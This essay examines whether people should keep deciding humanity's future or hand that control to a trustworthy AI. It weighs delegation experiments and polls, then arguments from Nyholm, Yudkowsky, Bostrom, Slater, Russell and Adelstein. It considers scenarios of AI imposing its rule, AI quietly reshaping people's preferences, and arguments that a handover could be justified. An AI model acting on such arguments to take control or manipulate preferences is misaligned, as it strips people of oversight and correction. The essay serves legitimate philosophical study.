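Hüholt and Szech think that some people talked themselves into trusting the AI to avoid responsibility. In the second experiment, some participants faced a real donation and others a hypothetical one. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating of AI's ability to make such decisions was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases. The effect is small, but people here seem to have trusted AI more because they did not want control, which complicates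 the idea that people want control because they distrust AI.

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, similarly suggest that AI gives people an easy and hard-to-monitor way to offload moral responsibility. The temptation may be greatest when a decision is hard. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, 17% of those who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. Choices about humanity's future would be harder still, so people might be especially eager to delegate them. That would be evidence about what people want, but making a decision ourselves is not less valuable because it is unpleasant.

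### Trading control for better results

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes three experiments on how people weigh control against good results. It reports 841 participants in total, but the three samples it describes add up to 631. In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each option promised a profit of 3% or 21%, and either gave the participant the final say or invested the money automatically. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

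Raising the algorithm's profit from 3% to 21% increased the average rating from 2.57 to 4.97. Giving participants the final say over the algorithm increased it only from 3.49 to 3.99. In the second experiment, participants invested a real £1, and having the final say made no detectable difference. Perhaps when people can make money, they care less about control than they say. But £1 is not much money, and having the final say only meant pressing a button to buy or abort.

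In the third experiment, participants imagined that an expert or an algorithm would choose them a date, with an accuracy of either 75% or 95%. Increasing the algorithm's accuracy by 20 percentage points raised the average rating from 2.89 to 4.19. Giving participants the final say raised it slightly more, from 2.66 to 4.36.

This fits Raz's idea that people should make some decisions for themselves, even if someone else would choose better. But a final say over dates is also useful, because even a matchmaker who is right 95% of the time sometimes picks someone unsuitable. A version with perfect matches would better test whether control matters for its own sake. The dating choices were also hypothetical, so the effect might shrink with real dates, as it did with real money.

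People may prefer to use an AI as an adviser even when it would do better on its own. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports this pattern in a negotiation experiment. One participant who preferred the adviser explained, "I still have full control", while another who rejected AI altogether wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". The paper treats both remarks as signs of algorithm aversion, but they may express different objections. A trustworthy AI would resolve the complaint about trust, but it would satisfy the wish for full control only if the participant wanted control as protection against the AI's mistakes.

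*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 possible uses across nine areas of life and work. Respondents were keener to automate a task if they trusted the AI, and less keen if they thought automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Many were happy for an AI to do most of the work but wanted to keep the final authority. This suggests that distrust is not the only reason for reluctance, because a worry about fulfilment is a reason to keep doing some things oneself however good the AI is. However, these are correlations, and a survey of everyday tasks is weak evidence about government.

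### What people want for society

Researchers can't offer participants a real handover of humanity's future, so the evidence at that scale comes from opinion polls. Pollsters seldom ask people to suppose that the AI is better. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did so for one task, asking 1,397 American adults whether they would rely on an AI tool, a human, or both to read medical scans if the AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% a human alone, and 81% both.

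Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. But a doctor who is less accurate overall may still catch mistakes that the AI misses, so someone who fully believed the proof might sensibly want both. The answer also doesn't show that people want to decide for themselves, since the doctor, not the patient, would read the scan. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented ten decisions, mostly involving serious risks, to representative samples in six countries. They gave some respondents information about the human's expertise, the algorithm's data, or both. Strong majorities preferred the human decision-maker, but that person was again someone other than the respondent.

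The IE University poll that Lechterman cites was about government itself. *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries. According to NBC Washington, the question was about reducing the number of national legislators and giving their seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. Among Europeans, 51% approved, but they were not agreeing to complete AI rule, because human legislators would have kept the remaining seats. Respondents also answered before ChatGPT existed and had to guess how well such an AI would work.

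*How the World Lives with AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, reports that 58% of the people it surveyed in 2025 trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but only 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. The latter figure was almost identical in another of the project's surveys, of 1,103 people in 69 countries, where participants strongly preferred AI help to human help in understanding issues and making their own informed choices. Someone can therefore think well of an AI and want it as an adviser. Even the 37% agreed only that an AI could decide better, and, as Estlund points out, knowing best does not give anyone authority over others.

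American polls about more advanced AI show widespread caution. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no restrictions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults about such systems. In this group, 65% said that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop them, and 66% said the same about human extinction.

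All six risks on the list, including losing control and dying out, scored between 61% and 66%. Among respondents who knew least about what AI can do, all six scored between 48% and 52%. Because the scores are so close, many people may have been expressing a general dislike of superhuman AI without weighing each risk, so the poll may not show that they mind losing control about as much as dying out. The pollsters also did not ask whether replacing human decisions would still be bad if the AI were safe.

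The same poll found that 64% of adults did not want superhuman AI under current conditions. This includes 30% who said nobody should ever develop it, although they could have chosen to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Some of them may think no such proof could be good enough, which is distrust. Others may object to superhuman AI even if it is safe. The people who would accept it once it was controllable had not agreed to give up control either, because humans would still control such an AI.

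### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can outperform all humans at most mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and until there was "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

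Distrust of AI could lead people to require public support as well as a guarantee of safety, because scientists can be wrong and a sceptical public provides another check. People might also require public support because developers should not expose them to a danger without their consent, but this reason weakens as the danger disappears. The demand goes beyond distrust only if the public is entitled to decide whether to create a superintelligence even when everyone knows it would be safe.

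The signatories stress different reasons. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the statement simply proposes requiring adequate safety measures. Bengio wants AI that cannot harm people, but also a much stronger public say in choices about "our collective future". Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, complains that AI developers have not asked humanity whether it approves. The announcement lists losses of freedom, dignity and human control alongside the risk of extinction. Since people could sign for any of these reasons, we cannot tell from the number of signatures how many would still insist on public support if safety were certain.

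The demand for public support also protects people's control only over the decision to build a superintelligence. A public that approved of building one could then approve of letting it make every later decision. People would have chosen the handover themselves, which might make the AI's government their own creation in Stilz's sense, but they would no longer be choosing humanity's course. The word "controllably" does more to protect their control after a superintelligence is built.

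People may not want even the decision to build advanced AI to be made by popular vote. When the institute's pollsters asked who should decide whether and how to develop it, the most popular answers included international scientific organisations and national regulators. People may see these bodies as acting for them, or may care more about the decision being right than about making it themselves.

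### Small decisions and the whole future

A participant who delegates one forecast can make the next one herself, so her willingness to delegate is weak evidence that she would agree to a permanent handover. If she refuses, that may be better evidence that she wants to decide for herself, because she cannot be refusing out of fear of never getting control back.

The experiments also mostly left people in charge of the goal. In the investment experiments, for instance, the aim was to make money, and the AI only had to find a good way to do it. The donation experiment comes closest to letting an AI choose the goals, since participants had to weigh a net for one child against vitamins for seven. Many were willing to leave that judgement to an AI they knew almost nothing about, but they gave up only one choice.

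Freundt and colleagues suggest that people with plenty of control value each piece of it less. If so, people might not much resist handing control to AI gradually. A man who doesn't mind an algorithm investing his £1 might not mind one choosing his insurance, his doctor or his town's bus routes, as long as he still had a say in other things. An experimenter who offered him these changes one at a time might find no wish for control until he had very little left.

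## If something remains, what is it and how much does it weigh?

A man who has gradually handed almost every decision to AI may want some of them back. Whether he is right to want that depends on what good deciding for himself did, apart from protecting him from bad decisions. People writing about AI have offered four more accounts of what that good might be.

Four imaginary arrangements make them easier to compare. Under human rule, people make the large decisions and a trustworthy AI only advises them. Under revocable delegation, the AI decides, but people can overrule or dismiss it. Under a permanent handover, everybody understands what they are giving up and agrees to let the AI decide forever. Under imposed rule, the AI takes charge without asking and governs well. Suppose all four lead to the same laws and the same prosperity, and leave people equally skilled and contented.

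Imposed rule, a permanent handover, revocable delegation and human rule are equally good if they have the same results and only results matter. Someone who objects only to imposed rule cares about consent. Someone who accepts revocable delegation but not a permanent handover cares about keeping a veto. Only someone who prefers human rule to revocable delegation wants people to make the decisions themselves.

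### Control over AI as self-control

Sven Nyholm asked whether people value control over AI only for safety, and he thinks the answer depends on who is controlling what. Controlling another adult is usually bad in itself. But philosophers since the Stoics have admired self-control as part of virtue, and others have treated it as part of autonomy or dignity. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that belong to a dignified life, and one of them is control over one's environment, which includes taking part in politics.

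Control over an AI could be a form of self-control if the AI is an extension of the people who use it. A hospital that gives an AI the hospital's goals acts partly through the AI, so if it loses control of the AI, it loses control of some of its own actions. Nyholm compares this to someone who drinks too much, gets into her car and loses control of it. He thinks control over AI mostly has constitutive value, as part of virtue, autonomy or dignity, but allows that self-control may also be good for its own sake.

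Such control can be indirect, like a passenger's control over where her chauffeur drives. Nyholm also thinks control comes in degrees and has several parts: how well the AI follows our values, and how far we can understand it, monitor it, intervene, and change or stop it. Revocable delegation could preserve much of each part. Under imposed rule, the AI might follow people's values perfectly and explain everything it did, but they could not intervene or stop it.

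The permanent handover is a harder case, because giving up control can be an act of self-control. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party is exercising self-control, but she gets the keys back in the morning. A generation that gave up control forever would also be exercising self-control, but it would deny its descendants the chance to do so.

Nyholm's idea works best for AIs that resemble tools. An AI that forms its own view of what is good and acts on it is hardly an extension of anybody else. If it is also a person, controlling it looks like controlling another adult. Nyholm's dilemma is that losing control of such an AI might be unsafe, but keeping control might be wrong. If the AI is trustworthy, only the objection to keeping control remains. So his view gives people a reason to build AIs that remain extensions of themselves, which he recommends, but no reason to control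 an independent AI they know to be good.

### Being overshadowed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, raises a different worry in *Amputation of Destiny*. His essay is about the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live in perfect health for around four hundred years and have nearly everything they want, while superintelligent Minds run their ships and cities. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was the urge not to feel useless.

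Yudkowsky thinks the Culture has the same problem as C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children fight the White Witch but the lion Aslan defeats her and never needed their help. He then makes a comparison much like the equal-outcomes one, suggesting that people would prefer to have the same technology, health, wealth and freedom without any Minds if they could. He imagines a critic objecting that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest, and replies that the critic has admitted the Minds are a necessary evil.

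He complains that people need "a destiny to make for themselves", and that jobs a Mind could do better in a flash do not give them one. His complaint is not about mistreatment or rule without consent. Revocable delegation would not solve this problem. People would keep their veto, but if the AI did everything important, they would still contribute little, like the children in Narnia. Even human rule might not help if people made all the decisions while the AI made all the discoveries. But an AI that seized power and used it only to prevent humanity's extinction might leave people plenty to do. On this view, as on Donahue's view of moral achievement, people need a share in the work.

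It is less clear whether the loss remains in an equal-outcomes comparison. If the trouble is that people feel useless, their unhappiness is an outcome of living with the AI, so the comparison excludes it. Yudkowsky suggests that one solution would be to design human-level minds with different emotions, so that they would not mind being overshadowed. If such people would have lost nothing, having a destiny matters only because of how people feel without one. If they would still have lost something, making a difference has constitutive value, as part of a life worth living. But Yudkowsky's appeal to what people would prefer is weak support for this second view, because a designer could remove the preference.

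Yudkowsky would like people to grow gradually into Minds and then decide what kind of galaxy to create. One reader objected that among billions of people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. If so, the problem has nothing to do with AI as such, and keeping humans in charge would not prevent it.

He would also rather the first superintelligence were not conscious, because a conscious one might take over as the main character in humanity's story. But an unconscious machine that cured every disease would leave doctors with just as little to do as a conscious one.

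### Purpose when nobody needs your help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up this wider problem in his book *Deep Utopia*. His website describes a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for practical purposes. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work. Deep redundancy makes even exercise and study unnecessary, because tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept and an AI could edit knowledge into their brains.

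Bostrom's main remedy is what he calls artificial purpose. He illustrates it with golf in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole with a club. If she only wanted it in the hole, she would drop it in by hand. By including the permitted means in the goal, people can rule out the shortcuts that would otherwise make their efforts pointless.

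The same approach would work for humanity's future. An AI can reach the goal of a good future for us, but if the goal is for humanity to choose a good future, no AI can do that for us, however capable it is. Choosing would then have constitutive value, as part of the goal. People can add any restriction to any goal, though, so this does not show that the restricted goal is worth having. It is fine to play golf for fun, but nobody should leave a disease uncured so that people can enjoy curing it. Yudkowsky would add that games lack lasting consequences, and he thinks such consequences are part of what the Culture's citizens are missing.

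Some of Bostrom's other purposes are less arbitrary. The Independent mentions making a gift by hand to express a particular feeling for someone, and Arena Magazine mentions honouring the traditions of one's elders and doing a favour that a friend needs one particular person to do. A machine could make a better scarf than a grandmother could, but it could not make one that she had knitted. Self-authorship might matter in a similar way. If earlier generations struggled so that later ones could govern themselves, people might honour them by continuing to govern themselves, which an AI could not do for them. Only people who care about that history have this reason, but for them it is a real one, and it holds even if an AI would govern better.

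Most of these purposes could survive under any of the four arrangements. Even an AI that had imposed its rule could leave people their sports, gifts and traditions. The exception is self-government, which requires people to make at least some of the large decisions.

Bostrom also questions whether people have to be useful to lead meaningful lives. Hammerton contrasts him with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory says a meaningful life has to produce value in the world. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people could do better in his utopia than they can now. If he is right, losing control of the future need not make anyone's life less meaningful. Even if it did, he thinks immense pleasure and beauty might make up for the loss. Hammerton complains that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh these goods against one another, but neither do most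 people who write about this.

### Is a decision ours if we never approved it?

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that designs policies from data about what citizens want and value. Everyone agrees that these policies are far better than the politicians' own, and eventually the politicians adopt whatever Landru proposes. When one of them ignores its advice and things go badly, the outraged public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all future decisions.

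By stipulation, Landru's laws are ones that citizens would support if fully informed. Slater thinks something is still missing, because the citizens have not authorised these laws. He compares them to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged even if she was about to order the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, he would not have wronged her, but the choice of furniture still would not be hers.

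Slater argues that this matters because of autonomy. He borrows the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable, and live by decisions that make them responsible for how their lives go. Slater applies this view to whole societies. Because autonomy is a feature of a whole life, he concludes that a society has to authorise its important decisions regularly. He also concludes that people need access to the reasons for a policy, even if some need help to understand it, because they are not responsible for decisions they know nothing about.

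The permanent handover therefore fails, even though everyone consents to it, because people would have authorised one enormous decision and none of those that followed. Slater does not say how often a society has to vote, but he considers whether a vote every fifty years on keeping Landru would be enough. Revocable delegation could also fail if people never looked at what the AI was doing, because they would have a veto but would not have authorised very much. An AI that drafted laws, explained them and put them to a vote would pass. Slater compares such arrangements to Ireland's use of a citizens' assembly to set the question for its abortion referendum.

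Making the AI trustworthy does not satisfy the requirement for reasons. People could know that a policy was right without understanding why, as most patients do when they swallow a pill. Slater wants explanations so that the decision belongs to the public, not just so that the public can catch mistakes. If the best policy depended on reasons that no human could follow, people would have to choose between the best policy and one they could authorise.

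Slater holds that authorisation has constitutive value because it is part of a society's autonomy, which may be good for its own sake. The argument is weakest when it moves from persons to societies, where Estlund's doubts about collective self-rule apply. For example, a woman who votes against a law and loses has not authorised it.

The arrangements compare as follows:

| What people need | Human rule | Revocable delegation | Permanent handover | Imposed rule |
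|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Yes | Yes, if they can understand and stop the AI | Only in the act of giving it up | No |
| A share in important work | Only if the AI leaves some | Only if the AI leaves some | Only if the AI leaves some | Only if the AI leaves some |
| Personal purposes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI allows them | Yes, if the AI allows them |
| Informed authorisation | Yes, if voters know the reasons | Yes, if they regularly approve its decisions | Once | No |

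Very little here requires people to make every large decision themselves. They could delegate decisions to an AI, with the power to revoke that delegation, and still have most of what they need, as long as they used their powers and the AI left them something to do.

### If the AI steps back

A trustworthy AI would presumably know that people wanted to decide their own future, and it might let them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AIs to aim only to realise human preferences, while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. He thinks such an AI would leave people a lot to do, because in the long run people do not want to become feeble and dependent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says that it would sometimes refuse to tie people's shoelaces, as parents do with their children. In *If We Succeed*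 (2022), he suggests that machines may "volunteer to stand back". He worries more about humans, who find effort tiring and may design AIs that are slightly too helpful.

Adelstein makes a similar point in defence of a handover, arguing that if disenfranchising people is wrong, AIs that are better than humans at moral reasoning should realise this and govern accordingly.

But part of the deference in Russell's design comes from the machine's uncertainty, which a sufficiently knowledgeable AI would not have. Suppose a machine is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 40% chance of costing them 10. Going ahead is worth

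0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

points on average. If people know what they want and can stop the plan, letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore gains 4 points by deferring. If it is 99% sure that people want the plan, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9, so it gains only a tenth of a point. If it is certain, it gains nothing.

An AI that knew exactly what people wanted would need some other reason to step back. It might do so to keep people capable, as Russell expects. But when the outcomes being compared are equal, people are just as capable either way, so the only remaining reason would be that deciding for themselves was worth something to them. That a good AI would step back therefore does not explain why self-authorship matters, because the AI would be responding to whatever value self-authorship already had.

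Russell warns that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An AI that wanted to satisfy everyone could give people control over their future, or it could raise a generation that never wanted control. If only satisfied preferences count, either would be enough. Most people would probably call an AI that did the second untrustworthy, but that judgment depends on a view about which wishes an AI ought to leave alone.

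### Control by permission

Suppose the AI does step back, and people run the world while it looks on. They now have control, but only because the AI lets them. This may be enough for Slater's purposes, since people do authorise their laws, but it is not enough for Pettit, because they are in the position of the slave with the kindly master.

A more awkward question for Yudkowsky's view is when the AI should step in. If it would do so before people made any serious mistake, they would be like a child learning to ride a bicycle while her father holds the saddle. She steers, but it is hard to say that she is riding. If the AI would never step in, it might have to watch a preventable catastrophe, which a well-meaning AI could hardly do. Luck's idea of optimal freedom suggests a middle course, in which the AI intervenes only to prevent something terrible. People would then control most of their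 future, except for the terrible outcomes, and the AI would decide which outcomes were terrible enough to prevent.

The AI could instead make its withdrawal permanent, perhaps by giving people an off switch that it could not disable. Canada offers a partial parallel. Until 1982, only Britain's Parliament could change certain parts of Canada's constitution. By then it did so only at Canada's request, so Canadians had little to fear from it, but they still went to considerable trouble to end the arrangement. Canada no longer governs itself by British permission, even though it was a British law that ended the arrangement. People could likewise receive control from an AI and then hold it in their own right.

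Someone certain that an AI would give her this much control would not need to insist on it beforehand. She might happily agree to a handover because she expected to get back the part she cared about, so her agreement would not show that she had stopped wanting human control.

### Can we define a trustworthy AI without deciding who should rule?

Descriptions of a good AI often include an answer to this question. In Redwood Research's account of successful deference to AIs, the AIs must remain "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction, to some group of humans or to an institution that humans ultimately run. By this definition, a trustworthy AI never takes final control, so it makes little sense to ask whether people should let it. Russell's AI keeps people in control to the extent that they want to be. Adelstein wants AIs that pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and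 they might conclude that people should keep little control.

These three AIs could all be competent, reliable and well-meaning, yet behave differently when asked to step down. If a survey asks people whether they would hand power to "a trustworthy AI", their answers will therefore depend on which of the three they have in mind. Someone who imagines Redwood's version could say yes without giving up anything she valued.

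One way round this is to describe the AI's abilities and its concern for people's welfare first, and then specify separately who has the final say, as the four arrangements do. This works for the first three, because a well-meaning AI could accept any of them. It may not work for the fourth, imposed rule. If ruling people without their consent wrongs them even when it benefits them, an AI that does so may not be well-meaning. If it does not wrong them, a well-meaning AI might impose its rule. So whether a trustworthy AI would ever take over depends partly on whether self-authorship matters, which is the question people hoped to settle by imagining such an AI.

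### Four ways to weigh the residue

In the earlier example, humans have a 70% chance of a future worth 100 points, so a fixed residue of 5 points means the AI needs a 75% chance to match them.

The residue might instead grow with the stakes. Perhaps deciding whether humanity should spread beyond Earth is worth a great deal in itself, unlike deciding where to put a bus stop, which is worth almost nothing. If the residue is always 5% of the value of a good future, the AI still needs a 75% chance of achieving it, however valuable that future is. This fits Slater's account best, because he thinks a society must authorise its important decisions but can leave minor ones to others.

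Alternatively, self-authorship might count only when things go well. Kant thought that self-control was good only when accompanied by a good will. A people that deliberately chose a catastrophe would have authored its future, but that is hard to see as a consolation. If self-authorship is conditional in this way, people have less reason to keep control the more likely they are to misuse it. In the earlier example, this lowered the tipping point only slightly. But if humans' own chance of success is only 20%, the AI needs a 25% chance with a fixed residue and only a 21% chance with a conditional one.

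Finally, perhaps no results could outweigh self-authorship. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that no reward can adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy, even to an AI that acts in their best interests. Before the American Civil War, slave owners justified slavery by claiming that slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

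But if that is true, the enslaved people were less happy as well as less free, so the example does not show that autonomy outweighs happiness. Krook also compares rule by AI to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who cannot make decisions in her own interests. But societies allow conservatorships because they think protection is sometimes worth the loss of autonomy, which counts against his view. Much of his fear is also of an AI that chooses people's jobs, partners and dinners. An AI that set humanity's course but left these choices alone would take away far less autonomy.

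The overriding claim is more plausible as a limit on what anyone may do to people. Someone could hold that no AI may ever impose its rule, whatever good would come of it, and still think people would be wise to hand control to it if it asked.

### Do large stakes make the residue irrelevant?

Adelstein argues that even if taking part in decisions matters, the stakes may be far too large for this to count against a handover. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that there might be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. If AIs would treat these minds better than people would, a handover might benefit billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised. He points out that disenfranchising one person would be worth it to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

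The earlier formula makes it easy to see how this works. Suppose that a good future is worth 100 million points instead of 100, because it includes other galaxies, and that the residue is still 5. The AI then needs a chance of only

70,000,005 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.70000005.

In practice, any detectable advantage would justify the handover. The argument therefore shows that self-authorship would almost never make a difference, but not that it is worthless, since a fixed residue could still break a tie.

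It isn't clear that the residue, the value of human self-authorship, grows with the stakes when most of those affected are digital minds. Humans who decide the fate of the galaxies would then mostly be governing others, and the part of the decision that concerns humanity's own future would be no larger than before. If anything, the value of self-government would be a reason to give digital minds a vote.

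Still, nobody can be sure how the residue behaves, and even a modest chance that it grows with the stakes makes a large difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that it is a fixed 5 points and a 10% chance that it is 5% of whatever is at stake. On average, she should value it at about 500,000 points, and the AI needs a chance of at least 70.5%. The margin is much smaller than at 75%, but it isn't negligible. Averaging this way has its own problem, because anyone who gave even a tiny chance to the claim that the residue overrides everything else would have to let that claim decide every case.

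Another reply is that the same argument would permit an AI to sacrifice everyone alive today for a slightly better distant future, since their welfare is also tiny next to that of a quadrillion times as many digital minds. Yudkowsky imagines someone accusing him of too much concern for the six billion people alive when he wrote, given the vastness of space and time. He answers that the past contains enough sacrifice already, and that he wants the future to go on as it begins, with concern for the living. His answer does not refute the arithmetic, but anyone who agrees with it has accepted that large numbers do not settle everything.

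People may not have to choose between the galaxies and self-authorship. The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, so leaving humans in charge of one would take almost nothing away from the rest of the future. Adelstein's own suggestion that people keep the solar system would avoid most of the conflict. The size of the universe gives wise AIs very little reason to take over Earth, even if it is a good argument for letting them decide what happens in other galaxies.
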